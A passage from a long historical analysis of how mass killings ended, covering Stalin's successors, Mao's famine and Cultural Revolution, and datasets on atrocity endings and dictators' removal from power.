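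The Soviet government also released groups that had not rebelled. In 1955 it removed several categories of people from the register of special settlers and amnestied Soviet citizens who had collaborated with the Germans, according to a chronology by European Memories of the Gulag. Tufts University's *Soviet Union*, a case study of German prisoners of war, calls Stalin's death the decisive factor in their return. West German lobbying had achieved little while he lived, but his successors freed 10,200 prisoners in 1953. In 1955 they agreed to return the remaining 9,262 after the West German chancellor made their release a condition of diplomatic relations.

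Most deaths among the German prisoners had come much earlier. The case study estimates that more than 400,000 died in Soviet camps after 1945, but annual mortality had fallen from 14.5 per cent in 1945 to 1.7 per cent by 1947. For the survivors, Stalin's death mainly meant an end to their captivity.

### Why his lieutenants ended the terror

Stalin's terror was dangerous even for the people who ran it. Yagoda and Yezhov were both executed. Jansen and Petrov list more than a dozen leading politicians on whom Yezhov had kept compromising material, including most of those who would matter in 1953. After Yezhov's arrest, Beria had him questioned about Malenkov and kept nearly twenty pages of the testimony until his own arrest. Beria still had those pages in March 1953, when he proposed Malenkov as head of the government and Malenkov made him his deputy.

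Lieutenants in this position gain from ending the terror, because if they later lose a power struggle, they are likely to survive it. But while the ruler lives, any lieutenant who suggests ending the terror is in extreme danger, because the others can save themselves by reporting that lieutenant.

The autumn of 1938 is an extreme example. Yezhov's men expected to be arrested, and they commanded armed police. One of them, Israel Dagin, headed the leaders' bodyguards. Yezhov later confessed to planning an attack in Red Square on 7 November, but Jansen and Petrov dismiss the plot as drunken talk, and Dagin had been arrested two days before the supposed date. The Leningrad NKVD chief shot himself, the Ukrainian chief faked his suicide and hid for five months, and the chief in Ivanovo province denounced his colleagues to Stalin.

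Once Stalin was dead, his lieutenants could stop the terror without overthrowing anyone. But one of them could restart it, and Beria controlled the police. Semukhina and Reynolds's *Soviet Police Developments, 1953–1985* describes how he strengthened his position by replacing key personnel in the merged ministry, while promoting the amnesty and transferring most of the police's economic operations to other ministries. His colleagues arrested him in June 1953 and later had him executed. Khrushchev justified this partly by claiming that Beria had released criminals in order to seize power. Tikhonov considers that claim absurd because Beria already had the secret police.

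The releases continued without Beria, which suggests they served the other leaders' interests too. Tikhonov describes him as the last major political figure in Soviet history to be executed, although several of his police associates were also executed. When Khrushchev's colleagues deposed him in 1964, they let him retire.

The successors' fear for their own lives accounts well for the end of the Doctors' Plot and of killing within the elite, but not for the amnesty of petty criminals, who were no threat to leaders like Malenkov. The cost of forced labour better explains those releases. Internal studies found that the Gulag cost more than it produced and turned many minor offenders, especially young people, into habitual criminals. Rivalry probably also sped up the changes, since Beria stood to gain by presenting himself as a reformer. None of this directly proves what the leaders were thinking.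 Their fear in particular has to be inferred from what had happened to others and from the files they kept on one another.

Stalin's successors had an interest in ending the terror, but not in a full account of it. In July 1937 Khrushchev, then Moscow's party leader, reported to Stalin that his province had registered 41,305 people for the coming operation, 8,500 of them to be shot. In 1956 he denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech to the party congress. According to a later interior minister, Malenkov was shown Beria's file on him in 1955 and took it home to destroy it.

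### What survived

The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power for more than three decades after Stalin's death. Repression declined but did not end, even for released prisoners. *For Stalin’s GULAG Victims, the Dictator’s Death Did Not End Their Travails* (Goble, 2013) reports research by the archivist Miriam Shprau on the difficulties former prisoners faced when they returned to ordinary Soviet life, which many of them called "the big zone".

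In 1962 Khrushchev allowed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to publish *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, a short novel set in a labour camp. After Khrushchev's fall the state banned the subject again until the 1980s. It still imprisoned political opponents, though far fewer than under Stalin, and kept a smaller system of camps. In June 1980 it issued another amnesty for prisoners in "corrective-labour institutions", marked "not for publication". *Amnesty for Prisoners* (1980), an item in *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground journal that recorded political arrests and trials, made the amnesty known.

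## Mao's campaigns: retreat, military order and a palace arrest

Like Stalin, Mao set quotas for executions and could call a campaign off. The Chinese Communist Party, which took power in 1949, began a campaign against supposed counterrevolutionaries in December 1950, and Mao gave each province a quota. Tufts University's *China* says local officials sometimes exceeded the quotas to get rid of political rivals. Provincial leaders tried to suspend the campaign in April 1951, but the killing sped up as local officials hurried to finish before they had to stop. In May, an alarmed Mao called a national conference, issued criteria for executions and required higher officials to approve them. Executions fell, with occasional flare-ups until mid-1952. A deputy security minister later reported 712,000 deaths, while Tufts estimates about two million.

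The famine of 1958 to 1962 was much harder to stop, because it grew out of the whole system of farming and grain collection.

### The retreat from the Great Leap

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, hoping to overtake British industry in about fifteen years. The party moved peasants into people's communes, banned private cooking and diverted farm workers to making steel. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective*, local officials competed to report impossibly large harvests, and the state took its share of grain from the reported figure, often leaving villagers with nothing. Meanwhile, the real harvest shrank from 198 million tonnes of grain in 1958 to 137 million in 1961, according to official figures in Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*.

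The World Peace Foundation dates the first reversals to 1961. According to Meyskens's *Mao Zedong*, in the early 1960s the party took less grain from the countryside, let households have their own plots again, reopened rural markets and brought back material incentives. It also cut total investment and put more money into agriculture. China went from net grain exports of 2.7 million tonnes in 1958 to net imports of 4.5 million tonnes in 1961.

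Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, led the recovery. Peasants in his native Hunan had told him that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. According to the 8964 Museum, he repeated this to a conference of 7,000 officials on 27 January 1962, and added that the Great Leap and the communes had yet to prove themselves. Mao deeply resented this. Lin Biao, the defence minister, defended Mao two days later. On 6 February Deng Xiaoping, the party's general secretary, fully endorsed both Liu's report and Mao's speech (Deng 1962, *Speech Delivered At An Enlarged Working Conference of the Party Central Committee*). The conference confirmed a policy retreat that had already begun.

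Mao had not lost control, and the retreat went only as far as he allowed. *Chinese Society amid Mao's Great Proletarian Cultural Revolution* (Radchenko, Torigian and colleagues, 2019) is a debate about a book by the historian Frank Dikötter, who believes the Leap had weakened Mao. Joseph Torigian replies that there is almost no evidence that Mao's ultimate authority was ever in question. He thinks Mao had almost certainly suggested what Peng Zhen, a senior party leader, should say at the 1962 conference, where some accounts portray Peng as Mao's challenger. During the famine some villages had contracted land to individual households, which farmed it in return for delivering a fixed quota to the state. Other leaders considered endorsing the practice, but Mao vetoed it.

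### Why the famine lasted so long

Officials were afraid to report the truth. In 1957 the party had invited criticism and then punished more than 300,000 people for offering it. Meyskens argues that this taught officials to keep quiet, with disastrous results during the Leap. In a comparison of about 1,400 counties where purges of local officials had varied in severity, He and Wu (2025) found that the purges frightened officials into exaggerating harvests and taking too much grain, and that more people starved as a result. In 1959 Peng Dehuai, then the defence minister, criticised the Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and gave his post to Lin Biao.

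News of the famine also spread slowly. The press did not report it, and the party restricted contact between localities, so villagers often believed that only their own district was starving. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda 2011) suggests that Beijing may have taken a long time to grasp the scale of the disaster. Whether the famine counts as an atrocity depends on what the leaders knew. But Peng had warned Mao in his 1959 letter that the policy was failing, well before the leadership reversed it.

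The state could not have ended the hunger just by taking less grain. In Sichuan, the province with the most deaths, Bramall calculates that rural grain supplies fell from 197 kilograms per person in 1957 to 133 in 1959. People needed about 200 to survive. If the state had kept to its 1957 share, villagers would still have had only 155. They needed better harvests or grain from elsewhere, but Sichuan was sending grain to other provinces.

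Bramall disputes the view that Mao and the central leadership bear almost all the blame for the famine. If central demands had decided who starved, he reasons, death rates should have been highest in fertile counties with good transport, where the state could collect the most grain. He found that death rates varied almost at random across Sichuan's counties, and concludes that local officials' responses decided the scale of the famine. Elsewhere in China, some officials saved lives by under-reporting harvests or letting people eat crops before they ripened. But every county was subject to the same national policies, so comparing counties cannot show how many people would have died without those policies. Bramall accepts that zealotry at the centre contributed significantly to the deaths.

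### Counting the famine's dead

Estimates of the famine's death toll run from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to History Today's *Famine Within Reach*. Ó Gráda puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million. Yang Jisheng, whose book *Tombstone* draws on years of partly secret research, estimated 36 million. Dikötter's figure is at least 45 million. A London Review of Books review, also titled *Tombstone*, calls that figure 10 million above most experts' estimates but "not preposterous".

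Much of the gap depends on what death rate researchers treat as normal, because only deaths above that rate count as famine deaths. Dikötter assumed ten deaths per thousand people a year. Ó Gráda considers this implausibly low, since the rate had probably been about 25 per thousand just after the revolution, less than a decade earlier. In a population of roughly 650 million, raising the assumed normal rate by one per thousand removes about 2.6 million deaths from a four-year total.

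The records are also unreliable. Families and officials often failed to report infant deaths, while some officials exaggerated the number of deaths so that the state would demand less grain. Bramall doubts that scholars will ever agree on a figure.

### Who did the killing in the Cultural Revolution

The retreat ended the famine, but Mao remained in power and at odds with the colleagues who had managed the retreat. He came to believe that private plots and rural markets were leading China back to capitalism. In 1966 he urged students, and later workers, to attack "capitalist-roaders" inside the party. Liu and Deng were among the early victims.

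Memoirs of the Cultural Revolution dwell on the cruelty of the student Red Guards, while histories focus on the battles between rival rebel groups. Walder set out to measure how many people died in each kind of violence between June 1966 and December 1971. He coded official local annals, published since the mid-1980s, for 2,213 localities and added fuller, mostly unpublished records for 103 of them.

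His coding rules were deliberately cautious. If an annal described widespread killing but gave no number, the coders entered zero. Two teams recorded casualties separately and disagreed on about a third of the figures, which they then checked against the originals. They could link 176,226 deaths to particular kinds of event.

| Cause of death | Deaths recorded by Walder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battles between rebel factions | 30,937 | 18% |
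| Other actions by rebels | 6,109 | 3% |
| "Cleansing the Class Ranks", a hunt for hidden enemies, mainly 1968–69 | 96,109 | 55% |
| "One Strike, Three Anti", a campaign against corruption and counterrevolution, mainly 1970 | 9,281 | 5% |
| Suppression of rebels by soldiers and police | 3,292 | 2% |
| Other actions by authorities | 21,696 | 12% |
| Perpetrator unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

Authorities were responsible for almost three-quarters of these deaths and rebels for about a fifth. Biased editing probably does not explain the difference, because the party's version of events stresses the chaos the rebels caused, which gave local editors more reason to play down killings by the state. The chronology that Tufts University uses places about 500,000 of 1.49 million deaths in 1967, the year of the worst factional fighting, but it too shows more deaths in 1968.

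Walder's national range of 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths rests on two calculations. He had internal figures for 17 localities outside the southern region of Guangxi, and the published annals for those localities included, on average, only 26.7 per cent of the deaths. For the lower end of his range, he took the death rate in annals that reported any deaths, applied it to the whole country and corrected for this underreporting, which gave 1.16 million. For the upper end, he applied the death rate in the 17 localities' internal figures, 2.1 per thousand, to a population of 731 million, which gave 1.53 million.

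Walder acknowledges that seventeen localities are a thin basis for a national estimate. A separate figure of 1,490,300, from a book credited to the party's own history institute, falls within his range. If the whole country had suffered as badly as Guangxi, where mass killings were unusually common, 2.42 million people would have died, which serves as an upper limit. Walder also estimates that 22 to 30 million people suffered imprisonment, beatings or other persecution.

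### Restoring order

By the end of March 1967 rebels had seized power in more than three-quarters of local governments, and troops had intervened in 70 per cent of localities. The troops did little to stop the rebels from fighting one another. Meyskens explains that Mao and his circle decided in 1968 to contain the fighting, partly because tension was rising on the Soviet border. The army set up revolutionary committees, which were local governments made up of officers, party officials and selected rebel leaders. The share of localities with a committee rose from 18 per cent at the end of 1967 to more than 91 per cent by November 1968.

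The deadliest phase began once these committees were in charge. Soldiers and police killed about 3,300 people in Walder's records while breaking up the rebel groups. The committees then hunted for class enemies and spies, and that campaign killed almost thirty times as many. Some people were executed after political trials, and others died under harsh interrogation or killed themselves. While Stalin's decree of November 1938 had abolished the tribunals that ordered most of the executions in the Great Terror, restoring order in China gave new local authorities the power to persecute almost anyone, at a time when no rival group was strong enough to resist them.

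The Soviet threat helped persuade Mao to end a destructive rebellion, but he replaced the rebels with a military-backed government that killed many more people.

The killing spiked again in early 1970, then declined. Lin Biao, Mao's designated successor, died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country after an apparent coup attempt. Torigian considers it almost impossible to establish what happened that night, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the army could have removed Mao.

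### Mao's death and the arrest of the Gang of Four

In his last years Mao played veteran officials against the radicals who had risen during the Cultural Revolution. Both groups relied on him for their authority. The leading radicals, later known as the Gang of Four, were Mao's wife Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen. Hua Guofeng, the premier, was Mao's chosen successor.

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Zhang and Wang Hongwen held two of the four remaining seats on the Standing Committee, the party's highest body, so Hua could not count on winning a vote there. He turned to Ye Jianying, the defence minister, and Wang Dongxing, who controlled the troops that guarded the leadership.

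On the evening of 6 October they called a Standing Committee meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing, supposedly to discuss a new volume of Mao's works. Guards seized Wang Hongwen and Zhang as each man arrived, arrested Yao when he answered a separate summons, and took Jiang at her residence in the compound. Hua's allies also took control of the national radio station. The Politburo met that night, approved the arrests and named Hua party chairman. The radicals' armed militia in Shanghai did not rise to defend them.

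According to Tufts University, Hua acted to prevent a coup, and in some readings he carried one out himself. The second reading fits the method better, because part of the leadership used armed guards to remove another part and asked for the Politburo's approval only afterwards. Stalin's successors had dealt with Beria in a similar way. But the four were not ruling China, and Hua already held the highest government post, so this was a coup against rivals for the succession. The party, the army and the police all survived it.

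Most of the mass killing had stopped by 1971, before the arrest, but the arrest removed the people most likely to revive Mao's campaigns. Mao's death was the more basic cause, because nobody had dared to move against his wife while he lived. The conspirators still had to act after he died, because the radicals held high office and controlled much of the propaganda system.

### Deng's return and the verdict of 1981

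Tufts dates Deng's rise to 1976, but he did not return to office until the summer of 1977. Torigian, drawing on newer Chinese research, rejects Hua's reputation for resisting both Deng's return and economic reform. He argues that Hua did not try to block Deng and that the two men had no real differences on the main economic questions. If he is right, the change of course had broad support among the surviving leaders and did not depend on Deng winning a power struggle.

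Deng then displaced Hua as the country's most powerful leader. The new leadership tried and imprisoned the Gang of Four. It also abolished the class labels that had marked families for persecution since the 1950s, and moved towards collective leadership so that no one could again dominate the party as Mao had.

In 1981 a party resolution condemned the Cultural Revolution and held Mao responsible for it. Tufts quotes a description of the resolution as portraying him as "a misguided ‘tragic hero’". The resolution criticised his decisions but left the party's right to rule intact. Xi Jinping has since concentrated power in a single leader again, as Meyskens observes, so the safeguard of collective leadership did not last.

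The party also remained willing to kill its opponents. In 1989 students gathered in Beijing's Tiananmen Square to demand democracy, and the party's leaders sent in tanks. Radchenko thinks the leaders feared a repeat of the Cultural Revolution. Tufts puts the casualties in the thousands, far below the toll of Mao's campaigns.

### Planned ending or change of strategy?

Tufts codes the Cultural Revolution as ending as planned, which fits 1968 to 1971 well. Mao disbanded the Red Guards, sent many of them to the countryside and kept control of the army throughout, much as he had curbed executions in 1951. But the label implies that he stopped once he had achieved his aims, and those are hard to determine. Radchenko asks why, if Mao's goal was to defeat his opponents, he did not stop in late 1966 or early 1967, when he had already sidelined them.

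Tufts University's alternative coding is "strategic shift," in which the perpetrators keep both power and their original goals. The party kept power after Mao died, but Meyskens finds that it gave up its revolutionary mission and stopped stressing class struggle, which had been the declared purpose of the violence. Strategic shift therefore fits well only if the original goal was party rule rather than Mao's revolution.

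The choice of label also depends on when the killing ended. The only large death toll Tufts gives for a single year after 1972 is close to 10,000, in the unrest of 1976, and that figure comes from one chronology. Without it, the dataset's threshold of 5,000 deaths a year would probably place the end around 1972, when Mao was still in charge. "As planned" therefore better describes how the mass killing stopped, while Mao's death and the policies that followed explain why it did not start again.

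### Did popular action matter?

In early April 1976 crowds filled Tiananmen Square to mourn Zhou Enlai, the previous premier, and to denounce the radicals. Security forces cleared the square on 5 April. The leadership blamed Deng and dismissed him, so the protests at first strengthened the radicals. By showing how unpopular the radicals were, the protests may have encouraged Hua and Ye to arrest them six months later. But the arrest required only a few leaders and their guards.

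Peasants had a more lasting effect. Dikötter argues that they undermined Mao's system by quietly dividing up collective land, trading and bartering. The disorder of the Cultural Revolution made this easier. In his view, Deng had "neither the will nor the ability to fight the trend". Radchenko finds some merit in this interpretation but thinks Deng may deserve more credit for pushing aside the bureaucracy, since officials often found it easier to defend the existing system.

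The history of household farming supports Radchenko. Peasants also turned to it after the Great Leap, and some leaders were willing to accept it, but Mao refused. After he died, it spread across the country and replaced the collectives. Peasants pushed for it both times but succeeded only when the leadership stopped resisting. The change came too late to stop any of the mass killing, but it made another famine like that of 1958 to 1962 less likely, because the collectives had enabled the state to take grain from starving villages.

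## Counts of how mass killings have ended since 1945

Foreign armies overthrew three of the six regimes, and a rebel army formed in a neighbouring country overthrew a fourth. In the other two, the Soviet Union and China, the killing stopped while the regime stayed in power. By contrast, about three-quarters of the largest mass killings since 1945 ended because the perpetrators had got what they wanted or had changed their methods. Foreign armies were the main reason the killing ended in about one case in eleven.

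### Forty-three very large atrocities

These figures come from Conley and Hazlett, who counted 43 episodes since 1945 in which at least 50,000 civilians died in a single country. Governments did most of the killing in some cases and non-state armed groups did in others. Prisoners of war and people who starved in camps count as civilians. Conley and Hazlett built the list from existing datasets and their own research, looking for the lowest credible death toll. They wrote a case study of each episode and asked outside experts to review the difficult ones. Tufts University acknowledges that the process is subjective and that not all experts will agree with the results.

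An episode begins in the first year in which at least 5,000 civilians died, and ends in the last such year before two years below that threshold. The World Peace Foundation, where Conley works, summarizes the results in *New Dataset and Typology*.

| Type of ending | Cases | Share | Average length | Share in recent decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 16 | 37% | 3.9 years | Falling |
| Strategic shift | 16 | 37% | 7.3 years (with defeats) | Rising |
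| Defeat of the perpetrators | 11 | 26% | 7.3 years (with strategic shifts) | Roughly constant |

An ending "as planned" can mean that the perpetrators won a war without wiping out their victims. In Nigeria, the federal government fought from 1967 to 1970 to recover Biafra, a breakaway eastern state whose people were mostly Igbo. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Nigeria*, Yakubu Gowon, the head of state, replaced his leading generals in 1969 with men he could control more easily. Biafra surrendered in January 1970. Gowon proclaimed that there was "no victor, no vanquished", and the Igbo rejoined the country without facing a campaign of revenge. The case study codes the ending "as planned" but also credits moderates in the government.

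Killings that ended as planned lasted about half as long as the others, but that does not mean that letting perpetrators win saves lives. The balance of forces probably explains much of both the length of the killing and the way it ended. A government that faces weak opponents can reach its goal quickly, while one that meets strong resistance is more likely to fight for years and then lose or change course.

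The dating rule can also affect what gets credit for an ending. In Colombia, supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties fought from 1948 to 1958 in what became known as La Violencia. World Peace Foundation's *Colombia* reproduces yearly death estimates from a 1973 survey of 5,800 people. The estimates fell from 8,650 in 1953 to 900 in 1954 and 1,013 in 1955, then rose sharply to 11,136 in 1956.

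Applying the rule strictly to those figures, which do not separate civilians from fighters, would end the episode in 1953. That year, General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla seized power and declared an amnesty that 6,500 guerrillas accepted. Choosing an end date later in the decade gives more credit to the National Front, the two parties' 1957 power-sharing agreement. The case study treats the amnesty as a turning point and the later agreement as what effectively ended the large-scale killing.

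### Fewer planned endings

In their summary of the project's findings, de Waal and colleagues place the move from planned endings to strategic shifts in the mid-1980s. In a 2016 volume of case studies, they place it in the 1990s. During the Cold War, they argue, a state could use overwhelming force against civilians until it reached its goals and still keep its standing abroad. Afterwards, democratization, international mediation, peacekeeping and a stronger emphasis on human rights made that harder.

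Burundi had both kinds of ending. In the 1970s and 1980s its Tutsi-dominated army answered attacks by Hutu groups with massive force, and the violence subsided once the army regained control. After 1993 Hutu rebels were strong enough to hold territory, and the fighting reached a stalemate. Some leaders on both sides favoured moderation, and other countries pressed for a settlement. The genocide in neighbouring Rwanda influenced them too.

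Indonesia shows how easily such an opening could close. The violence in Indonesian-occupied East Timor ended with independence. President B. J. Habibie was trying to liberalize the state after decades of military dictatorship, the Timorese had skilled leaders with supporters abroad, and Australia threatened to intervene. The government then decided to let no other territory leave, and in Papua it combined military crackdowns with limited concessions.

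The trend rests on forty-three cases over about seven decades, or roughly six per decade, so coding two or three recent cases differently could make the change look much smaller. The case studies do offer reasons for the trend beyond a change of heart among perpetrators. Burundi's government faced an enemy it could not defeat, and Indonesia's was under pressure from abroad.

### Foreign armies and peacekeepers

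Conley and Hazlett attribute four of the 43 endings mainly to armed foreign intervention, and three of those four involved regime change. Two of the four are almost certainly Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Uganda under Amin, since Tufts University codes both as international defeats. Bangladesh, where India defeated the Pakistani army in 1971, is a likely third, because the SSRC also judged that intervention decisive.

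The fourth is harder to identify, and it may not be Bosnia. The war there ended soon after NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, but Conley's own chapter in the 2016 volume argues that the bombing cannot explain how the wider killing ended, although it helped break the siege of Sarajevo. Bosnian and Croatian troops had also reduced the territory the Serbs held, and regional alliances had shifted.

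If all four interventions are among the eleven defeats, domestic forces brought about the other seven, though "domestic" describes some of them, such as Rwanda's RPF, only loosely. Foreign governments also influenced many endings without sending troops, often by encouraging perpetrators to adopt less violent policies.

None of the 43 atrocities ended because of a neutral peacekeeping mission. In Darfur, in western Sudan, a ceasefire and a small group of African Union monitors helped reduce the violence, according to Alex de Waal's chapter in the 2016 volume. The violence did not decline further when a much larger UN mission with authority to use force arrived later.

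The dataset behind the finding on peacekeepers includes only killings that reached 50,000 deaths, so it would exclude a massacre that peacekeepers stopped after 500. It can therefore show that neutral missions have not ended atrocities on this scale once they were under way, but not how often they have kept smaller ones from growing.

### The Targeted Mass Killing dataset

A dataset with a far lower death threshold includes some of the killings that stayed small. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) identifies 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017. An episode needs only 25 deaths in a year, but the killers must belong to an organized armed force and be trying to destroy or intimidate an ethnic, religious or political group. The episode ends when annual deaths fall below 25. If the same force starts killing again after at least one full calendar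 year, that counts as a new episode.

The researchers wanted to include failed attempts at genocide. A widely used earlier dataset, from the Political Instability Task Force, counts a genocide only after killers have destroyed a substantial part of a group over more than six months, so it leaves out attempts that peacekeepers or other outsiders may have stopped. Possible examples are East Timor in 1999 and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011. The researchers also think South Sudan was at significant risk of genocide in 2013 and that the UN's intervention prevented it.

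The 201 episodes total just over 524 years of killing, or about 2.6 years each. Conley and Hazlett's 43 cases average about six years, even though they are counted as over at a much higher death rate. The two sets divide killing into episodes differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most targeted killing stops long before it reaches the scale of those 43 cases.

Since 1989, a shrinking share of ongoing episodes has met the researchers' main threshold for genocide, which is at least 1,000 deaths and evidence of intent. They take this as a sign that attempts have become less likely to escalate since the Cold War. The share could also have shrunk because journalists now report more small massacres, but better reporting cannot easily explain why the number of genocides also fell after peaking in 1992.

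The dataset gives a written account of how the killing in each episode ended, with exact dates where possible. Butcher and colleagues do not sort these accounts into types, and their statistical analysis is about why episodes begin, so the dataset has no figures comparable to the 37, 37 and 26 per cent. It is most useful for showing how many killings a threshold of 50,000 leaves out, and that outside intervention may have contributed to some of the early endings.

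### Bellamy's survey

*When states go bad* (Bellamy 2015), an earlier survey limited to killing by states, also found that armed intervention from abroad was "extremely rare". Around half of the cases since 1945 ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had accomplished their goals. Bellamy concluded that advocates should stop treating armed intervention as their first option.

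His "around half" is lower than the 74 per cent of Conley and Hazlett's cases that ended as planned or by strategic shift. Part of the gap may come from his leaving out killing by rebels and other non-state groups. The categories also differ. A strategic shift can follow military stalemate or foreign pressure, so someone sorting endings by who made the decision might not attribute it to the perpetrators alone. In both surveys, though, perpetrators often stopped without losing a war.

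Bellamy argues that outsiders should try to change the perpetrators' incentives or encourage dissent within the ruling elite. He warns that arming rebels can lead to a long civil war with more atrocities, which he considers the worst outcome. Negotiating to protect the perpetrators' core interests might stop the killing, though it may feel immoral.

That advice assumes that the perpetrators have limited aims. It would have been little use against the Nazis, who kept murdering Jews even when Germany was short of workers and losing the war. It fits governments that kill to keep power or win a war, and Conley and Hazlett's figures suggest that such governments are more common.

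### Why the best-known regimes are unusual

Foreign defeat ended half of the six regimes but only 9 per cent of the 43 cases. One likely reason for the gap is that defeat helps make a regime's crimes known. After Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge, the government it installed had a strong interest in publicizing their crimes and controlled the places where they had happened. It interviewed households across Cambodia and announced that 3,314,768 people had died. Khmer Rouge officials admitted to about 20,000 deaths. The new government's figure was too high, partly because its method did not allow for scattered families and added bodies from mass graves to deaths already reported.

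Perpetrators who stay in power can keep their records closed and discourage investigation. Stalin and Mao still became infamous without losing a war, because their death tolls were so large and their countries so important that their crimes were hard to ignore.

The best-known genocides also had unusually extreme aims. In the World Peace Foundation's *Striking Parallels*, Conley calls the Holocaust anomalous because Europe's Jews had no armed force and posed no security threat, and because the Nazis killed across a continent. She argues that in most cases a government faced a real threat, such as a rebel offensive, and responded by attacking the entire civilian group it associated with the rebels.

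The share of the targeted group that died was usually far smaller than in Rwanda. Conley estimates that about 3 per cent of Darfur's population died from killing or starvation between 2003 and 2005, and about 5 per cent of Guatemala's indigenous people in the early 1980s. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's 1988 campaign killed 50,000 to 100,000 of roughly 3.5 million Kurds. A government that is not trying to exterminate a group can decide that it has won, or that killing no longer helps, while most of the group is still alive. If the aim is extermination, the killing is more likely to continue until someone defeats the killers or few of the group are left.

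Conley and Hazlett's starting date excludes the defeat of Nazi Germany. Adding it would only raise the number of endings by foreign intervention from four of 43 to five of 44, or 11 per cent. The same date excludes Stalin's Great Terror, which ended on his own orders. The only deaths in Stalin's Soviet Union that the project includes are those of German prisoners of war after 1945.

Counting episodes instead of regimes has a larger effect. It gives more weight to endings that the perpetrators chose, because a regime can call off several campaigns but can fall only once. The World Peace Foundation's *List of Cases*, which covers an earlier set of forty, has two entries for China under the Communists, one for the civil war and the consolidation of their rule and one for the Cultural Revolution. It also has two for the Congo, because large-scale killing resumed there in 1998 after an ending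 that Tufts University codes as planned.

Still, counting episodes rather than regimes cannot explain the whole gap. Foreign intervention accounts for half the endings among the six regimes. For four interventions to make up half the endings here too, the 43 episodes would have to come from only eight regimes, but the list of forty includes many more countries than that.

The result also depends on which deaths count. The World Peace Foundation tried to exclude deaths from the general conditions created by a war or a government's policies, unless the perpetrators had direct control of the victims. It uses a minimum of 50,000 deaths for the whole Biafra conflict, although Nigeria's blockade is estimated to have caused a million. It also leaves out the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which killed many times more people than the Cultural Revolution. That famine ended when China's leaders changed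 their policies, so counting it would add another case in which the perpetrators stayed in power.

Other definitions produce different sets of cases. Angola's civil war is on the list of forty, but Butcher and colleagues exclude two parts of it that the Task Force counts as genocide. They found that most civilian deaths were from hunger and disease, and that retreating soldiers on both sides were as likely to kill their own supporters as anyone else's. In Sudan's first civil war, the Task Force counts one genocide from 1956 to 1972, while Butcher and colleagues found only two massacres that met their definition, both in 1965.

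Counts also leave out some killings for lack of data. The World Peace Foundation omitted the war in northern Uganda between the government and the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, because no credible yearly figures exist. That war killed an estimated 64,000 to 100,000 civilians.

All of these counts also weight each case equally, so a killing of 50,000 people counts as much as one of a million. Anyone studying how the very worst regimes ended could reasonably give Cambodia and Rwanda more weight than Colombia, which would raise the share of endings by defeat. But weighting by deaths would again mean drawing conclusions from a few exceptional cases.

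### How far other codings could move the totals

The World Peace Foundation classifies Darfur and the Cultural Revolution as ending "as planned", but both are among the nine cases with a second coding. Moving the Cultural Revolution to its second coding, strategic shift, would leave 15 planned endings and 17 strategic shifts. If Darfur also moved to strategic shift, the totals would be 14 and 18, or 33 and 42 per cent.

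The table shows how much each total could change if an analyst recoded all nine cases. The Cultural Revolution is counted as a strategic shift, and the other eight are recoded in whichever way changes each total most.

| Type of ending | Published coding | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 16 (37%) | 7 (16%) | 21 (49%) |
| Strategic shift | 16 (37%) | 10 (23%) | 25 (58%) |
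| Defeat | 11 (26%) | 4 (9%) | 19 (44%) |

These are outer limits, and the actual alternative counts almost certainly fall well inside them. There would be 19 defeats only if eight of the nine disputed cases became defeats, which is implausible because analysts can easily disagree instead about whether a government achieved its aims or adjusted them. The finding that most endings were not defeats is therefore much more secure than the even split between planned endings and strategic shifts. Even in the extreme case, 24 of the 43 endings, or 56 per cent, would not be defeats.

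All 43 cases are mass killings that have ended, so they cannot show how often mass killing continues for decades, and the average lengths calculated from them may be too short. Recoding the cases cannot correct for this. Butcher and colleagues found that the number of targeted killings under way rose again after 2011, following a long decline. Conley wrote *Striking Parallels* during the war in Gaza, when she estimated that about 2 per cent of Gaza's population had died. She compared Israel's campaign there with the earlier atrocities she had studied, but could not classify how it ended because it was still under way.

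## Statistics on coups, assassination attempts and uprisings

None of the six regimes fell to a revolt that began among the people living under it. Revolt looks more effective in statistics on dictators in general. Between 1946 and 2008, popular uprisings removed twice as many dictators as foreign armies did, though coups removed far more than either.

### How dictators lose office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power in those years by "nonconstitutional" means. He excluded natural deaths and departures under the regime's own rules, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

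| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by regime insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Khrushchev's fall in 1964 is included. Leaders who lasted less than a year may have been easier to overthrow, but coups remain the most common exit even when those leaders are excluded.

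Uprisings and pressure to democratize together account for about a fifth of the total. That probably understates what crowds can do, because insiders sometimes desert a ruler only after the public has turned on him. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's Communist dictator, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, but the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he resign. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Ceauşescu was arrested within three days, and a firing squad shot him and his wife after a brief military trial. Svolik counts this as a popular uprising, though it succeeded because the army changed sides.

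The share of autocrats ousted by revolt rose from 4 per cent during the Cold War to 12 per cent afterwards, according to an update of Svolik's data to 2012 described in SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. These seem to be shares of all departures, including lawful ones, so they are not comparable with the 11 per cent in the table. In 2010–2012 the share was a quarter, but that period is short and includes the Arab Spring.

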